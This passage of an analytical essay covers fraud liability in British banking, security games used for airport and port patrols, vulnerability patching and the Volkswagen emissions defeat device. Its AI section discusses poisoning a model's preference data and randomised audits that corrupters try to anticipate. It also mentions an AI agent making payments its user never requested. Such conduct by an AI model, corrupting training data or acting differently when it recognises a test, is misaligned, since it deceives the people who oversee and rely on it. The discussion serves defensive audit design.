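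This explains why British banks might have spent too little, but not why they spent more than US banks and got less for it. The likely reason is that the burden of proof also affected what banks learned. US banks needed evidence to win a dispute, and many installed video cameras at their machines. British banks told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. A bank that dismisses complaints learns little about its own faults. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, a survey of failures in retail banking systems, found that most frauds resulted from implementation errors and management failures rather than technical attacks such as code-breaking. Complaints can reveal such errors, which stronger encryption does not fix.

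Four countries are a small sample, and their banking systems differed in other ways. A change of liability within one country is a better test, and Britain changed its liability rules in 2024.

### Free-riding among defenders

Protection can also fail because many firms share a loss. Suppose ten firms share a loss of 100 equally, and one of them could halve it by spending 20. The group would gain 50 − 20 = 30, but the firm would spend 20 to cut its share from 10 to 5. It does better to do nothing and hope that another firm acts, which economists call free-riding. The firm would pay for the measure only if it bore more than 40% of the loss, because 40% of the 50 saved is 20.

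In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian uses a city wall to illustrate three kinds of shared security. In the total-effort case, the city's safety depends on the sum of the builders' work. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the lowest point of the wall. In the best-effort case, the city has several walls, and its safety depends only on the highest one.

In Varian's model, firm i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs it cᵢ per unit, and a working system is worth vᵢ to it. With two firms, each maximises

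P(F(x₁, x₂))·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where P is the chance that the system works and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts. Under total effort, a firm adds protection until

vᵢP′(x₁ + x₂) = cᵢ

which means that one more unit costs as much as it is worth to that firm alone. The firm with the highest value relative to its cost is the last to stop, so in equilibrium it does all the work and the other free-rides. Together they would want more protection, because the sum that matters to the pair is v₁ + v₂. The result is the same under best effort.

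When a system is only as secure as its least protected firm, no firm gains by doing more than that firm does. The firm that values security least relative to its cost therefore sets the level for everyone. Adding firms with varied costs makes this kind of weakest-link system less reliable, but it makes a system that depends on the firms' total effort more reliable.

Liability can correct the incentive. Under total effort, Varian would make the firm that can reduce the risk most cheaply pay for the losses that a failure causes the others. In the example, a firm that bore the whole loss of 100 would spend 20 to save 50. But if the payment goes to the victims as compensation, they no longer lose anything from a failure and have no reason to take care. This does no harm in Varian's simple case, where the victim's effort was unnecessary anyway, but he warns that overgenerous compensation could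 lead people to seek an injury. When security depends on the weakest link, everyone's care matters, so he recommends a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took less care than a set standard.

### Britain's reimbursement rule

In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, for instance to buy a car that doesn't exist. British banks already had to refund payments that a customer had not authorised, but only a voluntary code covered payments that a customer had been tricked into making. Firms that had signed the code returned 68% of their customers' losses in 2023. The firm that held the fraudster's account generally paid nothing, although only that firm could have frozen the account or refused to open it.

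Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required payment firms to reimburse victims. If someone loses £10,000, the sending firm normally refunds it within five business days, and the receiving firm bears half the cost. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and may refuse to pay a customer who ignored warnings or otherwise failed to meet a "standard of caution", unless a vulnerability made it harder for the customer to avoid the fraud. The rule does not cover transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or ordinary disputes about faulty goods.

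When the two firms split a loss equally, either will buy a defence that prevents losses of at least twice its cost. That includes the measure in the ten-firm example, but not the one that costs 6 and prevents losses of 10, because each firm would save only 5. A bank that used to refund its customers in full now bears half of the loss, so on paper it has less incentive to stop fraudulent outgoing payments. Receiving firms, and sending firms that used to refuse most claims, have a much stronger incentive than before.

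### Fraud before and after

The fullest study is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned. It uses data from 23 firms that handle 95% of payments on Faster Payments, the main UK system for instant transfers. The study compares April to December 2023 with the first year of the rule, dating each scam by the day the victim paid. After seasonal adjustment, the value of fraud was 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year. Fraud fell from £181 to £116 per million pounds sent. Firms reimbursed 65% of losses, up from 54%.

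Because the rule applied to every firm at once, the evaluation had no untreated group for comparison. Its best evidence that the rule reduced fraud is the difference between firms. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Some of that gap may be chance, since firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to do better in the next. But the interviews also suggest that the rule had an effect. One firm that had never signed the voluntary code said that the new liability had prompted a review led by its chief executive and was the main reason it invested in fraud controls.

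Since October 2023, the PSR had also been publishing how much fraud each large bank suffered and how much it refunded. Firms used these figures to compare themselves with competitors, but Frontier Economics found no evidence that publication had led to any specific action against fraud.

The banks' own totals went up. The yearly figures below come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the industry's trade body. The last row, from LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026), covers only six months.

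| Period | Lost to push payment fraud | Returned to victims | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £420.7m | £174.7m | 42% |
| 2021 | £583.2m | £257.7m | 44% |
| 2022 | £485.2m | £285.6m | 59% |
| 2023 | £459.7m | £287.3m | 62% |
| 2024 | £484.0m | £271.7m | 56% |
| 2025 | £576.4m | £354.3m | 61% |
| First half of 2026 | £316m | £205.7m | 65% |

UK Finance counts a fraud when a firm closes the claim, and its figures include transfers abroad and losses of larger businesses. This timing matters most for fake investments, which victims take up to 18 months on average to report. Fake investments made up about two-thirds of the increase in 2025, and victims probably made many of the payments before the rule took effect.

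That explanation is weaker for 2026, when first-half losses were 22% higher than a year earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* (2026), purchase scam losses rose 24% to £66 million and advance-fee scam losses rose 73% to £34 million. These two types of scam account for nearly half of the increase, and victims usually notice them sooner than a fake investment. Frontier Economics' data stop in September 2025, so the evaluation cannot show whether the early improvement lasted.

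Reimbursement was 88% over the first 18 months and 89% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the PSR (2026). Both rates would be lower if they included claims that firms judged to be outside the rule. Frontier Economics found that the share of all confirmed losses refunded ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, although differences in record-keeping explain part of that range.

Some fraud also moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses on transfers abroad were fairly stable until 2023, then rose from £21 million that year to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule. Which? (2026), a consumer group, also reports a sharp increase in fraudulent transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule does not cover either.

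Whether the rule was worth its cost depends heavily on how much fraud it displaced. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on fraud prevention and administration, against the £73 million fall in fraud, for a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracted £39 million on the assumption that the rule had caused the entire rise in fraud abroad. The result was between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The evaluators still think the rule was worth its cost, because fraud would probably have grown without it, but nobody can measure how much it would have grown.

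### Will customers become careless?

The usual objection to reimbursement, as in Varian's model, is that customers have less reason to check whom they are paying if the bank refunds the loss. Some may also invent a fraud to get a refund. The deduction of up to £100 leaves victims with part of the loss. The full deduction would be about 15% of the average purchase scam loss in 2025, which was £671. The standard of caution serves as a negligence rule for customers.

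The PSR sees no indication that people have become significantly less cautious. Firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care over the first 18 months, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. Frontier Economics found that firms had rejected only 0.2% of claims for fraud by the customer.

But these numbers include only the carelessness and invented claims that firms can prove, and the real totals may be much higher. Firms told the evaluators that the standard of caution was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm used it to reject more than a quarter of its claims and others never used it, so the rejection rate depends heavily on company policy. A few firms also suspected more invented claims than they could prove.

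A January 2025 survey found that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, so the first year was a weak test of the objection that refunds make people careless. Low awareness also makes it unlikely that a change in customers' behaviour caused the early fall in fraud. If more people learn about the rule, they could still become less careful, most likely with small purchases. But even fully insured customers have some reason to be careful, because a refund doesn't remove the distress of being deceived.

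### Why most weaknesses go unused

Reimbursement does little to punish fraudsters. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, and the rest of the refunds came out of the payment firms' own funds. Under the deterrence condition, the rule works by giving firms a reason to make each fraud attempt more expensive and less likely to succeed. That can be enough to deter fraud, because most fraudsters operate on thin margins.

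Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) tries to explain why most internet users appear to escape harm each year even though most neglect some precaution. If security were only as good as its weakest link, most of them should be harmed. The paper argues that an attacker who targets millions of people faces their combined defences rather than each person's weakest point, so the attack has to be profitable on average, not merely possible in a particular case.

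Their example is a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding a dog's name costs 50p, that one account in 10,000 opens this way, and that each of those yields £1,000. Finding the names of a million people's dogs costs £500,000 and brings in £100,000. Attacking the 100 vulnerable accounts alone would be profitable, but the attacker doesn't know which ones they are and loses £400,000 by trying them all.

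Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) concludes that a mass attacker needs either costs that scale well or an efficient way to find viable targets. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) uses the second need to explain why scammers tell a story that most readers recognise as a scam. Answering people who will never pay is expensive, so the fraudster saves money if only the most gullible reply. An attacker who must work on each victim looks for visible wealth and ignores the vast majority of people, according to Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*.

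Defenders therefore shouldn't assume that attackers will find and use every gap. Closing a gap that costs more to exploit than it yields protects almost nobody. But an unprofitable gap can become profitable if the cost of exploiting it falls. In the dog example, the attack breaks even at 10p per name. If software finds names for 5p, the same million names cost £50,000 and the attacker makes £50,000, even though the banks have changed nothing. AI reduces this kind of cost in fraud, where it can personalise messages to many victims, and in the search for software flaws.

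The argument also assumes that the attacker must spend time or money again on each target. That isn't true of tax schemes, because a promoter who finds one can sell it to many clients. Attackers may also start using a previously unused gap when defenders close a better one, as the growth in fraud abroad suggests.

### Platforms and AI developers

UK Finance complains of an "asymmetry of liability", since banks are the only companies that must reimburse victims, although most scams begin elsewhere. In 2025, 66% of cases started online and 17% over telephone networks. The banks would gain from sharing the cost of reimbursement, but their argument is the one Anderson made against banks in 2001. Some evidence also suggests that platforms could do more. In a trial, UK Finance shared intelligence with a major platform, which then detected 30% more fraudulent adverts.

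Splitting the loss among more payers, however, weakens each one's incentive to prevent fraud. If two banks and a platform each bore a third of the loss, a defence would have to prevent losses of three times its cost before any of them would buy it alone. Varian's rule would instead place the loss on whoever can prevent the fraud most cheaply, who may be a different party for a fake advert than for a phone call. The PSR has promised data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use, and its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the reimbursement rule for December.

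The same reasoning makes a stronger case for holding AI developers liable for some losses than for others. A developer can refuse to help with a scam, but a fraudulent sales letter often looks like an honest one, and a bank that sees the money going to a new account may have better evidence. The case for liability is stronger when the model is at fault, for example if an AI agent makes a payment that its user never requested. The user cannot retrain the model, and a developer that could blame the user would have as little reason to look for the fault as the British banks had.

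If the developer had to pay regardless of fault, users might give their agents careless instructions, as Varian's model predicts. A negligence rule would avoid that, but a court would have to decide how much testing is enough while testing methods are still changing. Neither rule would deter much if the possible damage exceeded everything the developer owned, a limit that also applies to Becker's fines.

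## Airport patrols: random inspection

Airport police cannot search every car, and anyone planning an attack can watch for weeks to see where they do search. The police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) used to run one vehicle checkpoint a day. They moved it from road to road in a fixed order, so an observer who worked out the order knew which roads would be unguarded on any date.

The fix was to have a computer draw the schedule at random, with more weight on the places where an attack would do the most harm. The method uses a model called a Stackelberg security game, named after an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first. The defender, who has too few patrols to cover everything, commits to a set of probabilities for where to patrol, and the attacker studies them before choosing where to strike.

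### One patrol and two targets

A target is anything the attacker might strike, such as an airport terminal. Its coverage probability is the chance that a patrol is guarding it at a given time. Each target has four payoffs: the defender's and the attacker's if a patrol covers the target during an attack, and the defender's and the attacker's if no patrol does. If the coverage probability is c, an attack on the target is worth on average

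c × (attacker's payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (attacker's payoff if uncovered)

The attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff, given how likely each target is to be patrolled. The defender anticipates this response and chooses the patrol probabilities that leave the defender best off. These probabilities cannot add up to more than the number of patrols.

Take a zero-sum game, in which whatever the attacker gains the defender loses. There are two targets and one patrol, which guards A with probability c and B the rest of the time. An attack on an unguarded target pays the attacker 10 at A and 4 at B, and an attack on a guarded one pays −2. The average payoffs are

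A: 10(1 − c) − 2c = 10 − 12c

B: 4c − 2(1 − c) = 6c − 2

| Schedule | Attack on A pays | Attack on B pays | Attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard B | 10 | −2 | 10 |
| Split the time evenly | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Guard A two-thirds of the time | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always guard A | −2 | 4 | 4 |

Guarding A more often lowers the attacker's payoff at A and raises it at B, so the attacker's best option is worth least when the two payoffs are equal. Setting 10 − 12c = 6c − 2 gives c = 2/3 and a payoff of 2.

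Suppose there were also a target C, worth 1 to the attacker when unguarded. C would need no patrols, because the attacker can already expect 2 elsewhere. Time the patrol spent at C would only make A or B easier to attack.

The best schedule in this example reduces the damage but does not deter the attack, because the attacker still expects to gain 2 by attacking and 0 by staying home. To make attacking worthless, the defender would have to guard A five-sixths of the time and B two-thirds of the time. That requires an average of 1.5 patrols a day, which means adding a second patrol on half the days. With only one patrol, the attacker's loss from meeting it would have to rise from 2 to about 6.3.

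Random patrols work even if the attacker knows the probabilities, as long as the day's draw stays secret. An attacker who learned each morning where the patrol was would strike the other target and gain 10 × 1/3 + 4 × 2/3 = 6 on average, three times as much as before.

### Patrols at LAX, on aircraft and in ports

ARMOR, the system at LAX, began scheduling vehicle checkpoints in August 2007 and dog patrols that November. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes a much larger game than the one above. For the dog patrols, the police had up to 784 ways to place their units, and an attacker could strike any of seven terminals or do nothing. The police do not know who the attacker will be, so the model includes several types, such as a well-financed terrorist and an amateur, each with its own payoffs and probability. The game is not zero-sum, because an attacker may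 welcome the publicity even if the attack fails.

Officers can override the schedule, for instance when they have intelligence about a particular road. If they force a checkpoint that the model would almost never choose, the software warns them, because frequent overrides would make the schedule predictable again.

A related system, IRIS, helps the US Federal Air Marshal Service assign armed marshals to international flights. Since April 2011, the US Coast Guard has used a third system, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, PROTECT was extended to New York in early 2012, and then to Los Angeles and Long Beach.

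A boat crew can pass a target briefly or stay and inspect it, so PROTECT assigns each activity a probability of stopping an attack. In *PROTECT*, An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) give the example of a target worth 150 to the defender if an attack fails and −50 if it succeeds. An activity that stops half of all attacks is worth 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × (−50) = 50. The researchers first tried to schedule visits to each target separately, but this required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and the Coast Guard felt that it micromanaged the crews. The researchers therefore grouped neighbouring targets into patrol areas, with nine in the Boston model.

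Users did not always recognise randomness. One Coast Guard user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test, and asked whether the program was faulty. If 60 patrols each start at a randomly chosen hour of the day, about two of the 24 hours will go unused on average. Spreading the start times evenly to "correct" this would make them easier to predict.

### What the agencies could measure

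Pita and colleagues used ARMOR's own model to compare its schedules with a uniform random schedule, which gives every terminal the same chance of a patrol. Three dog units on ARMOR's schedule did better than six on the uniform one. On one Friday, for example, the defender's average payoff was 1.37 with three units on ARMOR's schedule and −1.47 with six on the uniform schedule. But ARMOR chooses the schedule that is best under its own payoffs, so it was bound to do at least as well as any other schedule with the same number of dogs. The comparison shows how much it helps to weight the terminals if the payoffs are right.

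The field data are more limited. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) list seven checkpoint stops in January 2009 at which police found firearms, including 16 handguns and several rifles in one car. They call this encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody knows how many weapons passed the checkpoints unseen, and a driver with a gun is not necessarily planning an attack. The police had also received a larger budget and were running several checkpoints at a time instead of one, so they would probably have found more guns whatever schedule they used.

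The Coast Guard published a comparison of its patrols before and after PROTECT. Under the old schedules, crews patrolled little on one day of the week and a great deal on another, and they did not consistently visit the more valuable targets more often. Both patterns largely disappeared after PROTECT. This is good evidence that the software changed how the Coast Guard patrolled, but not evidence of how attackers responded.

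Two other findings from Boston are weaker. A Coast Guard team that plays terrorists judged that the patrols had become a better deterrent. Without any increase in resources, crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, where no reports had been documented before. But the team had meanwhile helped improve the guidance that crews received, so it was partly judging its own work, and nobody can separate the effect of the guidance from that of the schedule.

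The main purpose of such patrols is deterrence, which is also their hardest effect to measure. Taylor and colleagues explain that measuring it would require knowing how many attacks the security prevented. Airport police could in principle switch the system on and off on different days and compare the results, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. Attacks are also so rare that the comparison might take decades. Fraud teams have an easier task because they see many attacks, can often tell afterwards which payments were fraudulent, and can try several detection methods on the same data.

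Even if attacks on LAX measurably fell, the attackers might have moved to other targets. Taylor and colleagues count it as a success for LAX if an attacker strikes somewhere else instead. That is reasonable for the airport's police, but a government that pays for security everywhere would have to subtract the damage at the other target, much as Frontier Economics subtracted displaced fraud.

Claims of savings have the same weakness. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million, and they cite two studies. In one of these, *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020) modelled the airport patrols and the assignment of air marshals, and estimated large net benefits for both. Their model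 can put a value on an increase in security without a measure of how secure the airport was to begin with, but it assumes rational behaviour. They acknowledge large uncertainties about how far the systems reduced risk, and they varied their assumptions to put bounds on those uncertainties.

The figure is therefore best read as a model's output. The people behind it also have ties to the systems. Milind Tambe, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, helped to develop ARMOR and PROTECT, and von Winterfeldt works at the research centre through which the US government funded the evaluation of ARMOR.

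### If the payoffs are wrong

The payoffs are people's estimates. At LAX, security experts supplied them in interviews. In Boston, a firm of risk analysts valued each target by the economic damage, injuries and deaths an attack could cause. An attacker may value targets differently, for instance by their symbolism.

In the two-target example, suppose the attacker values B as highly as A, at 10. The defender still believes B is worth 4, so it guards B only a third of the time. An attack on B then has an expected payoff of 10 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 6. If the defender had ignored its estimates and split its time evenly, the attacker's expected payoff would have been only 4. A schedule that is optimal for wrong payoff estimates can therefore be worse than one that ignores payoffs.

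Taylor and colleagues accept that such models can be very sensitive to errors in the payoffs, but report some reassuring tests. When they multiplied the defender's loss from every successful attack by four, ARMOR's schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and its schedule for two changed slightly. Pita and colleagues found that the schedule hardly changed as the share of one attacker type varied from 10% to 90%. Neither test covers the mistake in the example. Multiplying all the defender's losses by four does not change the attacker's preferences, and varying the mix of attackers helps only if one of the types in the model resembles the real attacker.

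### What attackers can see

The model assumes that the attacker knows the coverage probabilities exactly. A real observer has to estimate them from a few weeks of patrols. At LAX, one checkpoint was in use less than 5% of the time in one week and about 24% in the next, so a short period of surveillance could be quite misleading.

In a zero-sum game this matters little to the defender. With A guarded two-thirds of the time, an attacker gets 2 on average from either target, even after misjudging the schedule or never looking at it. The assumption is cautious because it gives the attacker more knowledge than a real one is likely to have, and the schedule still limits the damage. The police can therefore tell the public about the system, which may even help to deter attacks. The same distinction between the odds and the draw matters to an AI developer deciding whether to publish how it scores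 a test.

When the game is not zero-sum, the defender's plan may depend on the attacker seeing the schedule and responding in a particular way, so it can fail if the attacker's surveillance is poor. Taylor and colleagues tested this in laboratory experiments. Volunteers played attackers trying to take gold guarded by pirates, in a game that imitated an attack on an LAX terminal, and earned money according to their results. The experimenters varied how much of the defence the players could see, from nothing to everything. ARMOR's schedules beat the uniform random ones in every condition, often by a wide margin. Although the volunteers were not real attackers, the result shows that ARMOR's schedules keep their advantage when people choose the targets and see only part of the defence.

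### Attackers who make mistakes

People do not always pick the best option, even when they can see it. A quantal response model allows for this by making better options more likely without making them certain. If an attack on target i is worth uᵢ on average, the chance that the attacker chooses it is

e^(λuᵢ) / (e^(λu₁) + e^(λu₂) + …)

where the sum runs over all the targets. The number λ (lambda) measures how closely the attacker follows the payoffs. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a perfect best response.

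Suppose the defender in the two-target example guards A 75% of the time instead of 67%. An attack on A now gains the attacker 1 on average, and an attack on B gains 2.5. A perfect attacker would always choose B, but an attacker with λ = 0.2 would choose A 43% of the time and average only 1.86, less than the 2 that the original schedule allows. The defender benefits because the attacker's mistakes now lead to a well-guarded target. But the defender gains 0.14 if it is right about the mistakes and loses 0.5 if the attacker makes none.

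PROTECT was the first deployed system to use such a model. For the payoffs in Boston, an attacker with λ = 0.5 behaves almost randomly and one with λ = 4 almost perfectly. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour advised the researchers to allow for a broad range of values. The researchers chose 1.5 because a schedule based on it gave the best average result against attackers whose λ values were spread evenly between 0.5 and 4. An and colleagues say choosing λ remains difficult.

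In their simulations, this schedule beat one designed for a perfect attacker across that whole range. Its lead grew when crews didn't follow the plan exactly, for instance because the Coast Guard had called them to other work. A schedule designed for a perfect attacker makes several targets equally attractive, as A and B are at c = 2/3, so missing a visit to any of them creates a weak point. The quantal response schedule usually has a single weakest target, so a missed visit elsewhere does less harm.

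However, the simulated attackers themselves followed the quantal response model, so the results show the schedule's advantage if terrorists make this kind of mistake. The evidence that people do comes from laboratory games, and a group that spends months planning one attack may make fewer mistakes than a volunteer playing for a few dollars.

### Old attacks as a test of new defences

Ports and terminals stay where they are, but the targets in computer security change constantly. In *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, Zhu (2025) argues that the classical assumptions of full rationality, perfect knowledge and fixed payoffs are increasingly untenable there. Security teams still have the same problem as the police, because they cannot fix every flaw at once.

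One rule for choosing which flaws to patch is to rank them by expected loss divided by the cost of patching. The expected loss is the value of the affected system, times the share of that value an attack would destroy, times the chance that somebody exploits the flaw. Counting how many past attacks the rule would have stopped can be a misleading test, because those attackers were responding to the old defences, and new patches change which flaw is worth exploiting.

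Suppose a company's software has three flaws and the company has time to patch two. The first and second each let attackers into its main server, where each break-in costs 10. The third lets them into a minor server, where each break-in costs 4. Of last year's ten attacks, eight used the first flaw and two used the third. Nobody used the second, because the first was slightly easier.

| Flaws patched | Loss if last year's attacks repeat | Loss if all ten attackers adapt |
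|---|---|---|
| First and third | 0 | 100 |
| First and second | 8 | 40 |

In the replay, patching the two flaws that attackers used looks best. Once the attackers adapt, however, they all move to the second flaw. The company would then have lost less than half as much if it had closed both routes to the main server.

Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025) study this problem in work they first presented, in *CyGATE*, as a simulator for choosing patches. In the simulator, an attacker and a defender each see only part of the situation and revise their beliefs about each other. The defender updates its priorities using new reports of what attackers are exploiting, and the attacker looks for whatever the defender has left open. The general point is in the title of a later version, *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*. A simulation can show that replay may pick the wrong rule, but not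 how often it does so in real companies.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) also gives direct evidence that attackers get round repairs. In its experiments, AI agents attacked and defended software in turn. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker then read the patch and found another way in. The rounds were part of continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials, and an attacker who could not read the patch would have a harder time. Still, a test that only repeated the original attack would have passed repairs that soon failed.

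### A proposal for auditing AI

AI developers also have fewer inspectors than places to inspect. Kim, Choo, Neoh and Tambe of Harvard propose in a 2026 paper that developers and outside auditors should assign their checks the way police at LAX assign dog patrols. They apply the idea to training data, pre-release evaluation and deployment.

Developers commonly train language models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Someone who supplies those judgments could corrupt some on purpose, and earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite found that corrupting 1% to 5% of such data can noticeably shift a model's output. In their game, the attacker chooses which judgments to corrupt, and the defender commits in advance to a rechecking policy that gives more weight to the judgments that influence the model most. The checks have to be partly random because the people who supply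 the data can often learn whose work the auditors tend to recheck.

Random checks can detect rare corruption, but they depend on the auditor recognising it. Suppose that 250 of 100,000 judgments are corrupt and the auditor rechecks 1,000 at random. The chance of drawing at least one corrupt judgment is about 92%. But which answer is better is often a matter of taste, so the auditor may not recognise a corrupt judgment. If the auditor recognises only one in ten, the chance of catching any falls to about 22%. Checking influential data more often would help, provided that somebody can identify it.

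For evaluation, the targets are fields of use such as coding, medicine and law, and the patrols are human experts and weaker AI models that look for dangerous behaviour. Coding errors may be common but fairly harmless, while medical errors may be rarer and much worse. The game's solution determines how much of the reviewers' time each field gets, and the reviewers then test the model with the usual methods. In deployment, the capacity of the better models is scarce, so a company has to decide which tasks they should handle, expecting failures and malicious prompts to concentrate on the tasks it leaves to weaker models.

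The "attacker" in these games is sometimes a person and sometimes the possibility that something goes wrong. Kim and colleagues treat the second case as a worst case, which can raise the average loss because unplanned failures do not move to wherever auditors are absent. In the two-target example, if failures are equally common at A and B whatever the patrol does, always guarding A reduces the average loss to 1, while the schedule designed for an intelligent attacker leaves it at 2. Auditors therefore need to know which kind of trouble they face to tell which schedule is better.

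Kim and colleagues acknowledge many other problems. To set the payoffs for training data, a developer must estimate how much harm each corrupted judgment would do. The data also change, and the people who supply them may collude. In evaluation, the payoffs should reflect rare disasters rather than the average error, and auditors have little data on real attackers. Human and AI reviewers miss different things, and no single framework yet covers both. Many tasks have several steps, so it is unclear what should count as one target. In deployment, the company has to learn each model's risks while using it, and new kinds of failure can quickly change the payoffs.

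These problems are more fundamental than those at LAX, where the police at least had a list of terminals. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiments. Its evidence is the record of the patrol systems, which shows that agencies can run such schedules and that the schedules do well in models and laboratory games. The method depends on auditors being able to estimate the payoffs for an AI system, and the patrol record provides little evidence about whether they can.

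Unlike airport police, AI developers can stage attacks safely. A developer could pay one team to study the audit policy and then corrupt a few hundred judgments in a test dataset. The developer could then count how many of the corrupted judgments are caught by weighted checks and how many by uniform random checks. Kim and colleagues call for realistic test environments of this general kind. The experiment would directly measure how many attacks got through, which Taylor and colleagues could not do at LAX.

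## Diesel emissions: passing a test that can be recognised

Random patrols work because only the police know each day's schedule. Exhaust regulators, by contrast, used to publish the whole test and run it the same way every time. A fixed test makes cars easy to compare, but it also lets engine software recognise the test, as Volkswagen's software did.

The rules were meant to clean the air. The proxy was the amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx) a car emitted in a laboratory. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. The defenders were the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB).

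### How the software recognised the test

In the main US test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds, covering the equivalent of 11 miles in about 31 minutes. The driven wheels turn, but the steering wheel hardly moves. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the full emissions controls when these readings matched the test and cut the controls back the rest of the time. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the emissions standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as the standard allowed. US law bans such software as a "defeat device".

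MotorwayAmerica's *EPA charges Volkswagen with diesel engine emissions controls violations* gives the first US count as 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines, from model years 2009 to 2015. Cars with 3.0-litre engines later brought the US total to about 590,000. Volkswagen said some 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

When parts of the exhaust system began to fail in 2012, Volkswagen engineers suspected that some cars were staying in the mode meant for laboratory tests during ordinary driving, which put extra strain on those parts. The company later admitted in its US plea agreement that the engineers responded by making the software better at recognising tests. They also installed the new version in cars that customers already owned.

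### The road tests

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in 2014, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. The ICCT had expected American diesels to be clean on the road and hoped to present them as an example to Europe. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove the cars on five Californian routes that included city streets, motorways and hills. They also drove one of the cars, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back.

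On the five routes, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit, so road conditions alone could not explain the excess. Both Volkswagens had passed CARB's test on rollers. They also cleaned their exhaust in different ways, so a fault in one device was an unlikely cause. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the older models trapped NOx in a catalyst and the newer ones treated it with urea.

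Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but CARB tested them again and still found too much NOx. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. That November, according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015), Volkswagen acknowledged that the problem went beyond the 3.0-litre models the agency had already identified.

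### Why cheating looked profitable

The cars had the equipment to clean their exhaust, but using it fully had drawbacks. The NOx trap used extra fuel and put more soot into the particle filter, while the urea system would have needed refilling more often than Volkswagen wanted. The company admitted in the plea agreement that its engineers had concluded in 2006 that they could not build a diesel that would both meet the new US limit and sell well enough.

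Suppose cheating was worth $1,000 a car to Volkswagen, including sales it would otherwise have lost. The gain on 590,000 cars would be $590 million. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, most of which went to buying back cars and compensating owners. Under the deterrence condition, with a total loss of up to $19 billion, cheating was profitable only if the chance of getting caught was below about 3%.

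In 2006 nobody had reason to expect a bill of that size. The obvious precedent was a 1998 settlement with seven makers of truck engines, whose software had also behaved differently in the test and on the motorway. The settlement cost them a little over $1 billion in total, including $83.4 million in penalties. If Volkswagen had expected to pay $1 billion on its own, cheating would have been worthwhile as long as the chance of detection was below 59%. The chance probably seemed much lower, because regulators did most of their checks on laboratory cycles that the software could recognise.

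The people who made the decision also had different incentives from the company. They needed a car to sell within a few years, and the company would pay most of any fine. Some of them were eventually punished. US courts sentenced one Volkswagen engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years, both in 2017. In Germany, Audi's former chief executive Rupert Stadler received a suspended sentence in 2023. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to prison, one for four and a half years. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, who had run the whole group, opened in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health. The sentences came eleven to nineteen years after the 2006 decision, so a manager at the time could easily have discounted the risk.

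### Testing on the road

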